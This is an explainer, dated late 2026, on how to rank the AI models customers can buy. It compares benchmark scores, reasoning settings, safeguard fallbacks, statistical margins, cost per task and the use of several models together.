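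Fable 5.2 remains a candidate because, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, developers can buy it from the company directly or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in mid-November, also remain candidates, as do Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon. Meta's Muse Wonder counts too because it is on Arena's leaderboard, which normally lists only generally available models.

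The best open-weight candidate is Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis named it the top open-weight model on 27 October, but Moonshot did not publish the weights until 4 November. Before then, anyone who wanted to run a model on their own hardware had to consider DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or GLM-5.3 instead.

### Matching versions and settings

Scores on a measure should all come from the same version of it. Otherwise Claude Fable 5.1, which Artificial Analysis put at 66 on an older version of the Intelligence Index, would seem to beat Fable 5.2.

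Reasoning effort matters almost as much. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's results at all five settings:

| Effort | Intelligence Index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 57 | 19.2 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 9.4 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 6.6 |
| Low | 43 | 3.1 |

A customer who never changes the setting gets the 52-point version, 5 points below the score in the headlines. That gap is as large as the one between Fable 5.2 and Carbon. This comparison uses each model's highest setting because its purpose is to show what a user could get. Default scores are more useful for someone who plans to keep the default settings.

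The last setting to fix is the safeguard fallback. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some testers of the first Fable 5 wanted a "pure" result for the model alone, while others wanted a "practical" one that included refusals and answers from the fallback model. Artificial Analysis took the practical approach and recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of tasks. The practical result is the right one for a question about access because it reflects what customers receive.

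Fable 5.2 scored 65 with its default fallback on. The fallback sends most flagged cybersecurity questions to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Claude Opus 5. Developers who don't switch it on in the API will probably get slightly worse results.

### The scores

The Intelligence Index scores for the OpenAI models, Carbon and Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the score for Fable 5.2 comes from its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The GDPx results come from *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues published for SemiAnalysis on 26 November 2026. A dash marks a missing value.

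| Model | Intelligence Index, version 5 | ECI | Arena text rating, 22 November | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 174 | 1,502 | 16.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 62 | In the top two | Not in the top 15 | 19.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Slightly above Carbon | – | 1,512 | 10.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | – | 1,527 | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | – | 1,507 | 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | – | Not in the top 15 | – |
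| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | – | 1,520 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | – | – | – |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | – | 1,512 | – |
| *Rough margin of error* | *Up to ±3* | *±3* | *±3 to ±9* | *±4 to ±5* |

The margins are 95% intervals, except the ECI's, which is a 90% interval based on the leading models in September. The margins for the Intelligence Index and GDPx are estimates based on the number of tasks.

GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 62 is calculated from Artificial Analysis's report that it gained 5 points on GPT-6 Astra, which had 57, so the actual score could be a point higher or lower after rounding. The scores for Argon and Kimi date from late October and may have changed slightly, since Carbon and Opus 5.5 have each gained a point since then. Muse Wonder's 44 is for the standard model, not for Muse Wonder Full, which Meta introduced with it. Opus 5.5's GDPx score is from the benchmark's launch on 1 November.

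The ECI column has the most missing values. Hong reports that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra hold the top two places but doesn't say which is ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra's score is therefore above its predecessor's 166, unless that value has since changed. The missing values for the other models aren't evidence that they are weak, so averaging only the available scores isn't a sound way to rank models.

### How firm is the order?

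Fable 5.2's 3-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on the Intelligence Index could be due to chance. If each total has a standard error of 1.5 points, the difference between two totals has a standard error of about 2.1 points, and two equally good models would differ by 3 points or more about one time in six. The 5-point lead over Carbon is less likely to be chance, since it exceeds the usual 95% threshold of about 4 points.

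GPT-6.2 Astra's lead on GDPx is even weaker. The benchmark has 206 tasks, so the 2.9-point gap to Fable 5.2 is about six tasks. The standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points, and two equally good models would differ by at least 2.9 points more than 40% of the time. Results for each task might narrow the uncertainty, as in the earlier example of models A and B.

Kan and colleagues write that Astra and Fable "remain decisively above all other models" in raw intelligence. GDPx supports this for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose 8.4-point lead over Carbon is too large to put down to chance. Fable 5.2 leads Carbon by 5.5 points, but two equal models would show a gap like that about one time in ten. On the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead of Carbon, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads it by only about 2 points. Together, the two measures are decent evidence that both models are ahead of Google's,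 but "decisively" is too strong.

Neither measure is enough to decide the order of the top two models. Fable 5.2 ranks first here because the Intelligence Index covers a wider range of work than GDPx and has far more tasks. Anyone who cares mainly about the fields in GDPx could reasonably choose GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What GDPx measures

SemiAnalysis built GDPx around the eleven fields in which it expects the best models to be most valuable: chip design, hardware design, materials science, biology, cybersecurity, software engineering, finance, quantitative trading, law, alignment, and AI research that improves AI itself. It left out others, such as government and real estate. Kan and colleagues argue that Fable 5.2 already costs more than many tasks are worth, so a test of frontier models should concentrate on tasks that are worth the price. Fourteen specialised data companies helped write the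 GDPx tasks.

The tasks are very hard. Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 12%, which leaves plenty of room to distinguish better models. Such low scores also mean that ranking first is little evidence of reliability. GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score so far, 19.3%, and would still fall short on most work like this.

Safeguards lower some scores because classifiers sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore made a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. OpenAI was first in both rankings, and they think either could count as the correct one. The main ranking is better for someone choosing a product, because customers can't get blocked tasks done either. But blocked tasks make some results hard to interpret as measures of ability. For example, Gemini 4 Neon scored highest in biology, probably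 because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused more often.

### Who leads in which kind of work?

GPT-6.2 Astra won GDPx overall, but Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering. Results on Artificial Analysis's separate Coding Agent Index support this. GPT-6.2 Astra did no better there than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than the model it replaced. Sol's drop came mostly from a test of questions about code, where it was more likely to leave out key facts.

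Anthropic's models improved at coding over the same period. By the company's own figures, Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 32.4% for Fable 5.1 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic published these figures about a week before OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, so they don't cover the newer model. If GPT-6.2 Astra is no better at coding than GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 is the safer choice for a software company.

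Artificial Analysis ranks OpenAI first on Terminal-Bench-Science. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also leads at building interactive 3D scenes, with a rating of 1,318 from human graders, against 1,271 for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 is first and OpenAI second on hard physics problems and factual knowledge.

Even in Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 doesn't have the top score on every test. On AutomationBench, a set of office workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%. On AA-Briefcase, the test of long business projects, Claude Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead of Fable 5.2, with 1,800 to 1,785.

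A smaller model can lead in a narrow field. On *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work from Surge AI, which supplies data to AI developers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored highest, at 10.8%. Fable 5.1, a larger model, scored 9.6%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 4.8%. These results don't include the November models, but an accountant would still learn more from them than from the general indexes, and could try Sonnet 5.5 before paying for a larger model.

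The Arena column looks almost unrelated to the others. Muse Wonder is 21 points behind Fable 5.2 on the Intelligence Index but 10 rating points ahead of it in Arena, which means it should win about 51% of votes between the two. Kan and colleagues describe a similar split on X, where many users were praising Neon and complaining about GPT-6.2 Astra. They think these opinions reflect how pleasant a model is to work with, and that most of the people posting don't have problems hard enough to show the difference in ability. They agree that OpenAI's new models are "extremely unpleasant to work with", which may matter more than ability to someone who mostly wants help with emails.

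All this makes it easy for a reader to pick the measure that favours a model they already like. The simplest protection is to choose a measure that suits the intended work before looking up the scores.

### What the best score costs

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same API price per token, but Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, about five times as many as GPT-6 Astra at max effort. The table shows what Artificial Analysis paid per task for four models. The figure for GPT-6.2 Sol is estimated from the statement that the model costs about 15% as much as GPT-6 Astra.

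| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | About $0.94 |

A thousand such tasks would cost about $26,500 with Fable 5.2 and under $1,000 with GPT-6.2 Sol. The extra 8 points may be worth the price to a company with a difficult engineering problem, where a wrong answer wastes weeks, but they almost certainly aren't worth it for sorting invoices.

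Fable 5.2 is also slow. It took 44 minutes per task on average, and at max effort a user waits almost four minutes for the first word of an answer. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work.

With a limit of $1 per task, GPT-6.2 Sol would be the best of these four models. With no limit, Claude Fable 5.2, at max effort and with its default fallback, had the highest Intelligence Index score on this date of any model on general sale in the United States. GPT-6.2 Astra came second, with a score close enough that the order could be wrong. This comparison covers mainly English text and excludes models kept in-house.

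### The same steps on two earlier dates

On 16 June and 28 October 2026, the model with the highest published score was one that ordinary customers couldn't use.

| | 16 June 2026 | 28 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Index version | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Highest score | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59 |
| Why customers couldn't use it | Withdrawn on 12 June | Open only to cyber defenders |
| Best available model | Claude Opus 4.8, 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
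| Next available model | GPT-5.5, 55 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 |

When Fable 5 came out on 9 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 64.9 points on the version then in use. Comparing that score with Opus 4.8's score on the new version would have made the gap between the two models in the June comparison look like 9 points instead of 4.

Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by one point, and GPT-5.5 cost little more than half as much, at $0.99 per task. On the ECI, the best available model was instead GPT-5.5 Pro. In June, according to ProPakistani, Epoch AI listed it at 160 and Fable 5, which was offline, at 161. Epoch AI's August data put GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Opus 4.8 at 158.3, but the intervals were wide enough that Opus 4.8 might have been better.

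The top two models on the ECI also swapped places. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5 in the August data and 0.8 points behind in the September data. This made no difference to someone choosing a model on 16 June, because one of the two was unavailable.

In October the best available model was Opus 5.5, though its lead over GPT-6 Astra was too small to rely on. Approved cyber defenders could also use Carbon. But Constantin noted that even Google's own table showed rivals ahead of Carbon on two tests. GPT-6 Astra beat it by 65.5% to 61.2% on FrontierSWE 2, a software engineering test, and Opus 5.5 led on OSWorld, which tests computer use.

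Carbon never ranked first on the index among publicly available models, because Fable 5.2, which scored higher, went on sale the day before Carbon's public release.

### Using more than one model

The procedure so far picks one model, but a person with API accounts at several companies can use all of them. Researchers in 2026 estimated how much this could help, using 21 models and 16 benchmarks in fields such as coding, medicine and factual knowledge. They assumed a perfect chooser that picked a model able to answer each question, if there was one. At the same cost, the chooser's error rate was 54% lower than that of the best single model on each benchmark. The reduction was 82% when the chooser could also pick the best of several attempts by each model.

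If the best single model gets 80% of the questions right, a 54% cut in errors would raise the score to about 91%, and an 82% cut to about 96%. The perfect chooser could also match the best single model's accuracy at 85% lower cost, since a cheap model can often answer an easy question as well. The researchers corrected for the luck involved in picking the best of many noisy results, which would otherwise have exaggerated the gain. In simulations, the gain grew as the questions covered a wider mix of topics.

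These figures are upper limits because they assume a perfect chooser, which nobody has. A real user has to guess which model will be right or recognise the right answer among several. Recognising it is fairly easy when a program can check the result. For example, a programmer can give the same bug to Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra and keep whichever fix passes the tests. If the models disagree on a legal question, the user knows that at least one is wrong but still needs a lawyer to find out which.
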